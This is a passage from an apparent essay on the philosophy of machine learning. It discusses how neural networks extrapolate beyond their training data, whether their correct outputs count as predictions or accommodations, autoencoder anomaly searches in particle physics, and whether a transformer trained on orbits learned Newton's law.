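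Scientific models often do much better on distant inputs than bounds of this kind suggest, as Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) point out in *Into the danger zone*, so an uninformative bound is not evidence that a model will fail. They explain this for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their exact values in one region determine their values elsewhere. For certain families of polynomials and networks, they prove that the error outside the training range shrinks towards zero as the number of noise-free examples grows. How far outside the range this works depends on how smooth the function is. In their experiments, networks learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and the solutions of equations for fluid flow. Errors on shifted inputs fell as the training data grew, though more slowly than errors on familiar ones. But the proof assumes that the true function is this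 smooth, which a finite set of measurements cannot establish.

### Three senses of interpolation

In mathematics, a curve interpolates data if it passes exactly through every point. Large networks often fit their training data this exactly, even when some of the labels are wrong. Hitchcock and Sober's reasoning about overfitting implies that such a network should do badly on new cases. *Fitting Elephants* (Mitra, 2021) uses a simpler method to explain why it doesn't have to.

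To answer for a new input x, Mitra's method finds the k nearest training inputs and averages their labels. In one version, the label of the i-th nearest input has the weight

wᵢ = ln(rₖ₊₁ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is that input's distance from x. As x approaches a training input, the distance falls to zero and the weight grows without limit, so the curve passes through that label, error and all. A little further away the weights even out and the errors largely cancel. Mitra scattered 50 noisy points around the line y = x and averaged over 20 neighbours. The curve stayed near the line apart from narrow spikes at the data points. For a broad class of functions, the method becomes as accurate as any method could be when there are enough data.

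By Mitra's formula, a model needs about a million examples to get within 0.1 of the best possible error if the inputs have ten dimensions, and about a hundred billion if they have twenty. Beyond the last data point, Mitra's curve goes flat, although the true line keeps rising. A model that fits its data exactly can therefore still do well on P, but the exact fit does not help it outside the data.

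"Interpolation" can also describe where a new input lies relative to the training inputs. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as the case where the new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolation as the case where it lies outside.

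A point is outside the hull if there is any direction in which it lies further out than every training point. In many dimensions there are so many directions that this nearly always happens. For N points scattered evenly through a d-dimensional ball, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to zero as d grows if N is below

2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion points, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern inside a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The network describes each image with 512 numbers. When they used ten of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With twenty numbers, 26% did, and with thirty, 1% did.

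Image classifiers almost never interpolate in the sense of staying inside the hull of their training images, yet they are often right, so they do not succeed because new images lie inside that hull. But the usual worry about interpolation is that models can handle only new cases of familiar kinds. This result does not refute that worry, because the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that, under the hull definition, high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the distribution has not changed. For example, a new photograph of a cat almost always lies outside the hull, even if the training images include many cats.

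Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull should be drawn in a different space. The networks classified handwritten digits and small photographs, and their last hidden layer had 128 units. A second network could compress the activity of those units to eight numbers, or even four, without making the classifications less accurate. In that smaller space, most test images were inside the hull. With sixteen numbers, about half were inside, but being inside mattered less than being close to a training example. Accuracy fell with distance from the training examples both inside and outside the hull.

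Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can mislead. They showed that common methods for flattening data into two dimensions put many corners of a high-dimensional cube inside the hull of the others, even though each corner is actually outside it. The two papers disagree about where to draw the hull but agree that it is a poor guide to when a network will be right. Distance from the training examples seems to be a better guide, at least for these classifiers.

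A third way to go beyond the data is to predict the effect of combining familiar factors for the first time. Suppose a field yields 2 tonnes of wheat untreated, 3 with fertiliser and 4 with irrigation, and nobody has tried both. If the effects add up, both together will give 5 tonnes. If the fertiliser works better in wet soil, they might give 7. The three measurements fit either assumption. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026), which deals with such combinations, reports that a model's behaviour outside its data depends strongly on its structure.

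Missing combinations can also mislead a classifier. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photo collection in which every camel stands in a desert. A network trained on those photos might misclassify a camel anywhere else. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) discusses family trees. The rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent applies even to people who are not in the training data. Some models instead learn a separate list of numbers for each person in the training data, so they have no numbers to use for a new person. Other network designs can handle new people.

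Recombination is not a lesser achievement. Deutsch's ancient Greek could work out the southern hemisphere's seasons only by combining two familiar ideas, the Earth's tilt and the warming effect of direct sunlight. Knowing how the two fit together made the inference possible.

### A parabola outside its range

Suppose someone trains a network on points from the curve y = x², with x between −1 and 1, and then asks for y at x = 3. The network uses ReLU units, a common type that returns zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged, so its graph consists of straight segments. Training can fit many short segments closely to the curve inside the training range, but nothing bends the last segment outside that range, so the graph continues in a straight line.

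Near x = 1, the curve has a slope of 2, so the last segment runs roughly along the line

y = 2x − 1

The network therefore gives about 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9, and about 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

Xu and colleagues found this behaviour in ReLU networks of many sizes, trained on several curves. They fitted straight lines to the networks' outputs just outside the training range, and the fit always scored above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. They also proved that the outputs of very wide two-layer networks approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin.

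Networks built from other units extrapolate differently. Rocha and colleagues trained three networks on y = x² between −3 and 3, and all three fitted that range almost exactly. Outside it, the ReLU network continued in a straight line. A network of sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, which are standard in language models, stayed near the parabola for a while and then straightened. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

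Even with one design, a network's predictions outside the training range can depend heavily on chance. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025), Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues trained the same network 1,000 times on the same noisy curve, changing only the random initial weights. The fits were nearly identical inside the training range, but over a wider range the typical error varied from about 29 to 185. Engineers sometimes train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning, but this isn't reliable. In a test by Rocha and colleagues, groups of networks made wrong predictions with high confidence on inputs far from the training data.

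Now suppose the model can only be a quadratic, y = a + bx + cx². Any three exact points determine a, b and c. The points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) give a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so the model gives 9 at x = 3 and is right everywhere else too. With less data and far less freedom than the network, it succeeded because it had the right form.

With a different truth, the same restriction does harm. The absolute value of x, which is x without its sign, has a graph made of two straight lines meeting at zero. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero continues it almost perfectly. The quadratic that fits it best between −1 and 1 is far off at x = 3:

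| True curve | True value at x = 3 | ReLU network | Best-fitting quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 9 | about 5 | 9 |
| absolute value of x | 3 | about 3 | about 8.6 |

These cases count against the claim in *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) that "a network knows nothing outside the support of the data". The paper bases this claim on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that some network can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like within a bounded region. The theorem doesn't cover inputs outside that region, so it doesn't show that every network fails there. Xu and colleagues got a two-layer network to extrapolate a quadratic correctly by giving it units that square their inputs. A four-layer network of the same units failed, because squaring repeatedly produces higher powers of x.

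### Why the data cannot choose

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that this problem affects all reasoning from experience. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The records support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first emerald examined after that date would be green under the first claim and blue under the second.

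Goodman argued that whether a word needs a date in its definition depends on which words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and a matching word, "bleen", would need a date to define "green", so the date in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is artificial. He proposed that people should prefer words like "green" because they have long relied on them successfully, which bases the preference on the history of people's reasoning rather than on the emeralds.

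The no-free-lunch theorems reach a similar conclusion, but a critic can object that most of the sets of answers they average over are patternless and that nobody expects the world to be like that. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, need only two smooth candidates. Suppose that two curves differ by a typical amount ε within the range where someone has made n measurements, each with random error of typical size σ. Whatever test the person uses to choose between the curves, there is one of them for which its chance of choosing correctly is at most

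Φ( √n · ε / 2σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If ε is a hundredth of σ, then 100 measurements give at most a 52% chance. A million measurements would be enough to tell these two curves apart. But for rivals that agree exactly within the range, as "green" and "grue" do, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50% however many measurements there are.

Aguilar and colleagues use the sine wave as an example. Between −π and π, it is almost identical to a certain ninth-degree polynomial, but at x = 3π the sine wave is at 0 and the polynomial is at about 800. They trained a network on the sine wave between −π and π. Between π and 3π, its average error was 156% of the wave's average size. When they gave the same kind of network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, that error fell to 0.3%. Both networks had an average training error of 0.3%, so comparing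 training errors could not have shown which one to trust.

### Newton's law and Mercury

Scientific theories also rest on assumptions that the data do not settle, and good theories have failed outside the range where they first succeeded, as Newton's law of gravity did for Mercury. After astronomers accounted for the pull of the other planets, Mercury's closest point to the Sun still shifted about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) a century more than Newton's law predicted.

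In general relativity, this point advances on every orbit by an extra angle, in radians, of

6πGM / ( a(1 − e²)c² )

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance from the Sun (half the long axis of its orbit), and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.104 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. Einstein did not adjust any of these numbers to fit the discrepancy. Because the effect is smaller for more distant planets, only about 4 arcseconds a century for the Earth, Newton's law could look exact almost everywhere else in the solar system.

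So theories can also fail outside their range, but the size of the failure matters. Mercury travels through about 538 million arcseconds in a century, so Newton's law was off by roughly one part in 12 million. The ReLU network was off by almost half at x = 3.

Newton's theory also failed in a way that astronomers could investigate, though the cause was not obvious. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues note that deviations in the orbit of Uranus had earlier led to the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers kept the law and added a planet. They tried the same with Mercury and searched for a planet they called Vulcan, but it does not exist. In both cases the theory gave a definite figure, and the fault could lie in either the law or the list of known bodies, whereas a network gives no such short list of possible causes when its prediction is wrong.

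### Where the right assumptions come from

Rocha and colleagues hold that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its structure is equivalent to the process that produced the data. This is too strict, since Newton's law of gravitation is not equivalent to general relativity and still worked extremely well for planets nobody had seen when Newton proposed it. A model with an approximate structure can generalise well if it roughly captures the features of the process that matter for the prediction.

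They also argue that when a network has helpful inductive biases, people put them there. Some of the evidence fits this. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 planets that orbit close to other stars and tested them on 481 that orbit further out. The models had to predict how long an orbit takes from its size and the mass of the star. By Kepler's third law, the logarithms of these quantities lie on a flat plane. A plane fitted to the logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the outer planets. A network had an error of 79% with the raw numbers and 61% with the logarithms, because nothing in its design favored planes. In the plane fit, the researchers had supplied the form of the law, as Kepler did for Gauss.

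The people who supply the bias do not always need a theory of the subject. In another test, Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to find tumours in stained tissue from three hospitals. It ranked a tumour patch above a healthy one 99.8% of the time on tissue from those hospitals, but only 75% of the time on tissue from a different one. When they used a physical model of how dyes absorb light to give all the images the same staining, the figure at the new hospital rose to 98%. Standardising the colours of each image without the physical model worked just as well. Someone still had to judge that colour differences between hospitals were irrelevant to cancer.

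A model may also acquire its bias from other data. Aguilar and colleagues gave stretches of the sine wave and its polynomial twin to TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on a large collection of time series. It continued both as sine waves, with errors of about 9% measured against the true wave, so it predicted the sine wave well and the polynomial very badly. Its earlier training had probably biased it toward patterns that repeat, much as long use leads people to prefer "green". Relying on that bias assumes that the new series resembles the old ones.

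A fourth possible source is a general preference for simple rules. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that large networks need some very broad bias to generalise well, and cites signs that modern ones may favour functions that short programs can compute. How far this holds for networks trained in practice is still unknown. Goodman's argument applies here too, because which program is shortest depends on the programming language.

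The claim that a model only interpolates can mean that it passes through every training point, which is harmless, or that it predicts only inside the convex hull of its training data, which is usually false. A model, like a theory, can go beyond its data if its assumptions hold there. If a physicist who already knew the law supplied those assumptions, the model's success far from its data is mostly further evidence for the law. Success is harder to attribute to prior knowledge when the model acquired the assumptions in training, so scientists have more reason to find out what it learned.

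## Whether correct outputs on unseen data are predictions

Machine-learning researchers call a trained model's output a successful prediction when it is right about a case that was not in the training data. By Roger White's definitions, the output is a successful prediction only if nobody built the model to give that answer. This is hard to judge for a neural network, because its makers wanted good answers in general and never considered most cases individually. Pizzochero and Ratti adapted White's definitions to trained models and concluded that most of the models' successes are closer to accommodation than to prediction.

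### Selection on patterns

White compares theorising to taking a theory off a library shelf. A theory is a proposition, so scientists who change it to fit the data have chosen a different theory. Pizzochero and Ratti think this comparison applies to machine learning almost unchanged. A network's design determines which functions are on the shelf, and training selects one of them by setting the weights. The weights and the input then determine the output, much as a theory and starting conditions determine a consequence. Suppose the output is correct by a standard independent of the model, such as a pathologist's diagnosis. It is an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and a prediction otherwise.

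Taken literally, these definitions would make every correct output on a held-out patch of tissue a prediction. Pizzochero and Ratti avoid this result by arguing that training selects a model on patterns rather than on individual inputs. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits, but a row of evenly spaced bars can be described in fewer. A trained network likewise describes how images and labels go together more compactly than a list of them all. Its correct output for an image is therefore an accommodation to the extent that the image contains patterns on which training selected the network.

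By this standard, a correct output on an unseen patch from the training hospital is a pure accommodation, at least if the hospital prepared the patch in exactly the same way, because the patch contains the same patterns of cancer and staining as the training data. A patch from a second hospital has the same patterns of cancer but different patterns of staining, so a correct output on it is partly an accommodation and partly a prediction. A pure prediction would require an input that shared no patterns with the training data, but then nothing in the training would connect the input to the right answer, and a correct output would be luck.

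Success on held-out patches is evidence against overfitting, whether or not we call it prediction. But it cannot show whether the model is detecting the cancer or the staining, so Pizzochero and Ratti hold that continued success when the source of the inputs changes is what confirms a model, even though that success is still mostly accommodation. However, success after a single change of source is limited evidence. The network that Aguilar and colleagues trained on tissue from three hospitals did much worse on tissue from another hospital until they standardised the colours.

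### A score for prediction

The tumour network's scores at the two hospitals, 0.98 and 0.94, do not show how far each correct output at the second was a prediction. Since nobody can list the patterns in a patch, Pizzochero and Ratti measured this using the network's own representation of the patch, the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its final step. Call this list z(x) for a patch x, scaled so that it is an arrow of length 1. The prediction score S is the average distance from z(x) to the representations of the k most similar training patches x₁, …, xₖ, divided by √2:

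S(x) = (1/√2) · (1/k) · Σⱼ ‖z(x) − z(xⱼ)‖

None of the 512 numbers is negative, so the angle between two of these arrows is at most a right angle, and the distance between their tips is at most √2. S therefore ranges from 0, for a patch whose representation matches those of training patches, to 1, for a patch at right angles to all of them. A small k shows whether the training data contain a patch very similar to this one, and a large k shows whether they contain many patches near it.

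With k = 10, the median S for correct outputs at the second hospital was 0.11, which corresponds to an angle of about 9 degrees. Nine in ten correct outputs had an S below 0.21, and the highest was 0.36. For wrong outputs the median was 0.19, or about 15 degrees. The network's confidence in its correct outputs fell as S rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85 at k = 100, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that models are least equipped to achieve the successes that matter most to people who value prediction.

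Pizzochero and Ratti found a similar pattern in ESM-2, a model with 650 million weights that Meta trained on tens of millions of protein sequences by hiding some amino acids and having it fill the gaps. They took 300 proteins whose database entries date from 2026, about five years after the training data, and hid 15% of the amino acids in each. ESM-2 filled 5,583 gaps correctly. Because the full training set was too large to process, they measured distances to a sample of 10,000 older sequences. The median S at k = 10 was 0.17 and the highest was 0.43. These are upper limits, since adding more training sequences can only bring the nearest ones closer.

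### What the score measures

The comparison between the two hospitals casts doubt on S. Correct outputs on held-out patches from the first hospital should be almost pure accommodations, while those from the second should be mixed. Yet the median S was 0.10 at both hospitals with k = 1, and 0.18 and 0.19 with k = 1,000. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as further evidence that the successes at the second hospital are mostly accommodation. But it could equally mean that S is insensitive to the difference in staining. Training pushes a network to discard whatever does not help it separate tumours from healthy tissue, so patches with very different colours can end up with nearly the same representation.

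Measuring novelty by a model's own representation has a more general problem. Newton's theory treats the Moon as a falling body, like an apple. The two would be close together in a representation space based on that theory, although nobody before Newton would have thought them similar. A theory is good partly because it shows a resemblance between cases that look unrelated. A low S might therefore indicate that a model has generalised successfully to something new, rather than that the case was familiar.

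Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, describe earlier work on image classifiers that used almost the same distance. Images far from the training data by this measure usually looked ordinary to people, but slight distortions made the networks misclassify them. This suggests that the distance measures what is unusual for a particular network, which is usually not what a physicist or pathologist means when asking whether a success was novel.

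The link between S and confidence is also partly built in. The tumour network computes its confidence from the same 512 numbers, and patches between its two main clusters, tumour and healthy, tend to have both a high S and a low confidence. ESM-2's representation averages over all the amino acids in a protein, so every gap in that protein gets the same S, however easy or hard it was to fill. Pizzochero and Ratti acknowledge that most new database entries are relatives of old ones. We would also need the scores of sequences unlike any known protein to tell whether 0.17 is low.

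The higher scores for wrong outputs are still a useful warning of possible error, and they are consistent with Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that classifiers do worse far from their training examples. They are weaker evidence about whether the correct outputs were predictions.

### Whether general relativity is different

The reasoning about patterns might be too broad, because it could also make almost every successful prediction in science count as an accommodation. Any theory that succeeds in a new case, other than by luck, relies on something that case shares with old ones. General relativity, for example, was right about the bending of starlight because the gravity that bends it also governs the planets, which astronomers had observed for centuries.

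Pizzochero and Ratti reply that two kinds of constraint determine which theory scientists select: the data they fit it to, if there are any, and principles that do not come from those data. Einstein relied on the equivalence principle, among others, so part of what general relativity implies about starlight comes from principles. They argue that the constraints on a trained model, apart from its training data, are generic and do not concern its subject, so nearly everything it yields about a new input comes from those data.

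According to the equivalence principle, no experiment in a small closed laboratory can distinguish standing on a planet from accelerating through empty space. A ray of light crossing an accelerating laboratory follows a curved path relative to the walls, so gravity must bend light too. In 1911 Einstein used this reasoning to calculate how much the Sun should bend passing starlight. The complete theory, which he finished in 1915, gives about twice that amount. For light that just grazes the Sun, the angle in radians is

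4GM / (c²R)

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. This comes to about 1.75 arcseconds. Einstein had no measurement of bent starlight to which he could have fitted it.

The principle was based on observations, though not of starlight. It generalises the fact that bodies of every material fall at the same rate, which Loránd Eötvös had confirmed very precisely before Einstein finished the theory. A network's inductive bias can be just as independent of its training data. The tumour network is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters all over an image. The assumption that a shape counts in the same way wherever it appears is therefore part of the network's design and was not learned from the slides.

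Inductive biases can also be specific to a task. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval (2026) observes that the most successful scientific networks tend to have designs tailored to their task. AlphaFold 2's design, for example, encourages its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Lemos and colleagues went further and built two of Newton's laws of motion into the network they trained on planetary orbits.

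General relativity is better set apart by how much the equivalence principle implies than by that principle's independence from the data, which an inductive bias can also have. The equivalence principle covers falling stones, light and clocks, and physicists can reason from it to kinds of effects that nobody has recorded. The triangle inequality only rules out impossible arrangements among outputs that AlphaFold 2 can already return. This is a difference of degree, and a model with enough theory in its design could come closer to general relativity, though much of the credit for its predictions would then belong to the theory.

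### Would success be a miracle?

Hilary Putnam defended scientific realism by arguing that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) adapt this "no-miracles" argument to trained models such as GraphCast, a network that forecasts the weather worldwide. They argue that a model's success supports the existence of hidden "quasi-representations", things inside the model that would count as representations if they were about anything. A quasi-representation need not be true or false, so their conclusion is weaker than Putnam's, and they think both realists and anti-realists can accept it.

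The argument depends on probabilities. Write Q for "the model quasi-represents its target" and E for "the model is successful". By Bayes's theorem,

P(Q | E) = P(E | Q) · P(Q) / P(E)

Suppose that 90% of models with suitable quasi-representations succeed, but only 10% of those without them do. If half of all the models in a field succeed, then half have suitable quasi-representations, as do 90% of the successful ones. If only a fifth succeed, then an eighth have suitable quasi-representations, as do about 56% of the successful ones. The inference from a model's success to its having suitable quasi-representations is therefore stronger in a field where models often succeed.

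Pizzochero and Ratti object that this depends on what counts as success. If success requires pure predictions, models almost never achieve it. If success on any unseen input is enough, a network that relied on one hospital's staining would pass, so the assumed 10% could be far too low. Success at a different hospital is better evidence, but they consider it mostly accommodation. They argue that such success would not be a miracle, because it is explained by how training selected the model.

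The last step is less convincing than the others. An orchestra's auditions explain why all its violinists play well, but not what enables any one of them to do so. Similarly, training explains why people ended up with a model that works on slides from the first hospital. To explain why the model also works at the second, we have to add that it picked up something the two hospitals' slides have in common. Pizzochero and Ratti give this explanation themselves, and they regard quasi-representations as close to their own real patterns. The two sides therefore disagree less about what models contain than about whether to call the evidence prediction.

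### Novelty without pure prediction

For Boge, a strong prediction concerns a phenomenon that nobody has observed. In some cases, he thinks the relevant standard is "use-novelty", meaning that neither the training data nor the model's design included information about the phenomenon. One of his examples is a network that processed the text of scientific papers and suggested materials that might turn heat into electricity. In tests using only papers from before a given date, researchers discovered about 20% to 45% of its top 50 suggested materials within the next 3 to 18 years. The network named particular materials and could have been wrong about them, as Mendeleev could have been about the missing elements.

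Champion, in *Strong Novelty Regained*, argues that Boge and Ratti, in earlier work, set the standard for novelty too high. Ratti held that machine learning could not change biologists' basic concepts, because biologists need those concepts to label the training data or interpret the results. Champion finds that both views rest on the same argument, that a model designed with scientists' existing concepts will not produce strong novelty, which is a change in how they conceive of a phenomenon.

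Champion replies that people can identify a phenomenon without understanding it. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. The labels recorded only where aftershocks had happened, so making them required the ordinary concept of an aftershock but no knowledge of what determines their locations. The network scored 0.849 on the same kind of measure as the tumour network, where guessing scores 0.5, while existing theoretical models scored 0.583. This gave researchers reason to think a much better theory was possible. They then found three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's outputs.

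Champion also thinks conceptual change is only one of several ways a result can be strongly novel. The aftershock network greatly reduced uncertainty about which ideas were worth pursuing. Other results overturn a definite expectation. For instance, physicists led by Mario Krenn used a computer search to design experiments that entangle particles of light. They expected two crystals to produce a state of at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but the search found one with ten. They had overlooked what happens when the crystals fire together.

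A result can also reveal a possibility that nobody had considered. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a model on records and photographs of defendants to forecast whether judges would detain them before trial. Ordinary people compared artificial faces based on the model's outputs and noticed that it associated looking well-groomed or heavy-faced with release. Astronomers have also used 49 measured properties to sort galaxies into ten new classes, without choosing the classes in advance. Champion counts such learning as strongly novel if it does not rely heavily on existing theories of the phenomenon.

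These examples show that people can learn something new from a model whose design uses theory, but not that the models made predictions in White's sense. Krenn's program, for example, searched through possible experiments whose results physicists could calculate, and found a design that nobody had thought of.

Pizzochero and Ratti also separate novelty from prediction. They locate a model's novelty in the connection it makes between inputs and outputs, and distinguish three forms:

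- *Novelty by supply*, the strongest, occurs when no theory connected the inputs to the outputs before. The network that linked the geometry of knots to their signatures comes close to this, since mathematicians had only suspected a connection.
- *Novelty by rivalry* occurs when a model makes a connection using patterns that differ from those in existing theories. The tumour network may be an example, because pathologists do not diagnose cancer from individual pixels.
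- *Novelty by improvement*, the weakest, occurs when a model makes a known connection more reliably. The aftershock network did at least this.

Pizzochero and Ratti consider a connection more novel the less its discovery depends on existing knowledge of the subject. But their defence of general relativity implies that a success is more like a prediction the more it depends on principles about the subject. Building physics into a network would therefore tend to make its successes less novel but more like predictions, which is a good reason to assess the two qualities separately.

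### Searching for the unexpected

A classifier's output is least reliable on inputs far from its training data, but these may be the inputs a scientist most wants to examine. The Standard Model, physicists' accepted theory of particles, does not include gravity or dark matter, and many searches for its favoured extensions have failed. Physicists have therefore developed ways to look for unusual collisions without first specifying how a new particle would behave.

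Boge and de Regt describe a method that uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a layer of only a few units. If x has N pixels and x̂ is the network's copy, a common measure of its error is

(1/N) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The inputs are images of jets, the cone-shaped sprays of particles that quarks produce in a detector. The network needs the narrow layer because a large network without one could learn to copy anything. With it, the network should learn to copy familiar jets well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large copying error marks a possible anomaly. Marco Farina and colleagues tested this on simulated data, with jets from top quarks as the anomalies. The method worked even when top-quark jets made up as much as 10% of the training images.

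Thorben Finke and colleagues then reversed the roles by training an autoencoder on top-quark jets and using it to look for ordinary ones. It did worse than picking jets at random. Top-quark jets have more structure, so the earlier networks had probably seemed to detect unfamiliar jets only because those jets were more complex and therefore harder to copy. Katherine Fraser and colleagues found that the best settings depended on the kind of anomaly and concluded that nobody can choose them well without some idea of what to look for. Boge and de Regt infer that physicists can make such searches more reliable only by depending more on theory.

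Even a perfectly reliable search would detect unexpected events without predicting them. Poisson could use Fresnel's theory to work out where a bright spot should appear before anyone looked, and the spot's absence would have counted against the theory. An autoencoder does not describe an anomaly in advance. A large error means only that the network copied a jet badly, which could be due to a new particle, a rare but known process or a fault in the detector. A search that finds no anomaly, as has happened so far with real collisions, does not refute any claim about nature that follows from the network.

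In Kuhn's terms, the network's training data supply part of the background against which an anomaly can appear. But Röntgen knew enough about cathode rays to see why a glowing screen was strange, which gave him something to investigate. An autoencoder's error gives a physicist much less to investigate. A single strange jet also does not amount to a discovery, because particle physics requires an excess of events over what the accepted theory implies. For Kuhn, a discovery only starts when someone notices an anomaly, and it is complete when scientists have learned to see nature differently. If physicists found such an excess, proposed a particle to explain it and calculated how else that particle should decay, they would have a prediction that further collisions could prove wrong.

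## Whether accurate forecasts show that a model has found the mechanism

Planetary orbits are a better test of whether a network has found the mechanism behind its data than searches for new particles are. People have known the law of gravitation for more than three centuries, and a computer can generate as many orbits as a network needs. Physicists searching for new particles do not know the mechanism behind them, so they cannot check whether a network has found it.

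### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Kepler inherited Tycho Brahe's observations in 1601. He used them to work out that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, a point off its centre, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He later found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. An astronomer with enough observations to fix the ellipse can predict where Mars will be in ten years, but the ellipse does not explain why Mars follows it.

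According to Newton, the Sun, of mass M, pulls on a planet of mass m at distance r with a force

F = G · M · m / r²

Dividing by m gives the planet's acceleration, GM/r², so the planet's own mass cancels out. A planet moving in a circle with period T has an acceleration of 4π²r/T². Setting the two equal gives

T² = (4π² / GM) · r³

This is Kepler's rule about periods, but it also shows that the constant in that rule depends on the mass of the body being orbited. Jupiter's moons obey the same rule with a different constant, from which astronomers can calculate Jupiter's mass.

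Newton's law also covers paths that are not ellipses. A body at distance r from the Sun escapes along a hyperbola if it moves faster than √(2GM/r). Qin (2019), in *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories*, notes that Kepler thought escaping bodies obeyed a different law.

The two accounts also use past observations differently. An ellipse describes a whole path, so an astronomer can fit it better with many past positions. Newton's law needs only the present position and velocity. Let r_t be the arrow from the Sun to the planet at step t, and let the steps be a short time Δt apart. Then, approximately,

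r_{t+1} = 2r_t − r_{t−1} − (Δt)² · GM · r_t / |r_t|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the Sun. Either method can forecast a planet's positions well, so accurate forecasts alone do not show which one a network has learned.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems of up to ten planets each, recording positions every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to give the next position from the earlier ones. They measured its accuracy with

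R² = 1 − Σ(q − q̂)² / Σ(q − q̄)²

where q is a true value, q̂ the network's output and q̄ the mean of the true values. A perfect score is 1, and always giving the mean scores 0. On new solar systems the network scored above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

To test whether the network had also learned Newton's mechanics, they developed an "inductive bias probe", which reveals a learner's assumptions through how it generalizes from a few examples. The researcher must first propose a set of quantities that determine what happens next. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which form the Newtonian state. The probe works as follows.

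1. Make 100 small data sets. Each pairs 100 orbit sequences with numbers calculated from the Newtonian state by a simple rule, and the rule differs between data sets.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each data set, which means training it a little further.
3. Run all 100 copies on the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the copies' outputs are.
5. Compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

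If m_D is the copy fine-tuned on data set D, the similarity of inputs x and x′ is

I(x, x′) = −(average over D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²)

A network with Newtonian assumptions would give similar outputs for similar states under every rule, as the oracle does. This network matched the oracle poorly, often giving similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also tested forces directly. They fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as labels, and many of the resulting arrows had the wrong direction or length. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the outputs. Five samples gave five different formulas. One was

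F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

which does not mention distance at all. A simple method that compared examples by their true state led to Newton's law in all five samples.

The test of the force's size has a weakness. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so no network can work out that mass from the planet's positions. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two labelled points from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that both move noticeably, and again got a formula unlike Newton's. The arrows are better evidence because the researchers scaled the forces on each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removed the masses from the task.

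Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on records of games, and the networks' suggested moves were nearly always legal. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to output the board, and some often got it wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. These networks had learned enough about the board to continue a game, much as a network can continue an orbit without computing a force.

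A network can learn from training and still score poorly on the probe. In Othello, a transformer that had not trained on any games scored about as well as the trained one at treating identical boards alike (0.71 against 0.70), and better at telling different boards apart (0.84 against 0.62). But when the researchers fine-tuned both to say which colour had more pieces, the one trained on games was right 96% of the time, and the other 75%.

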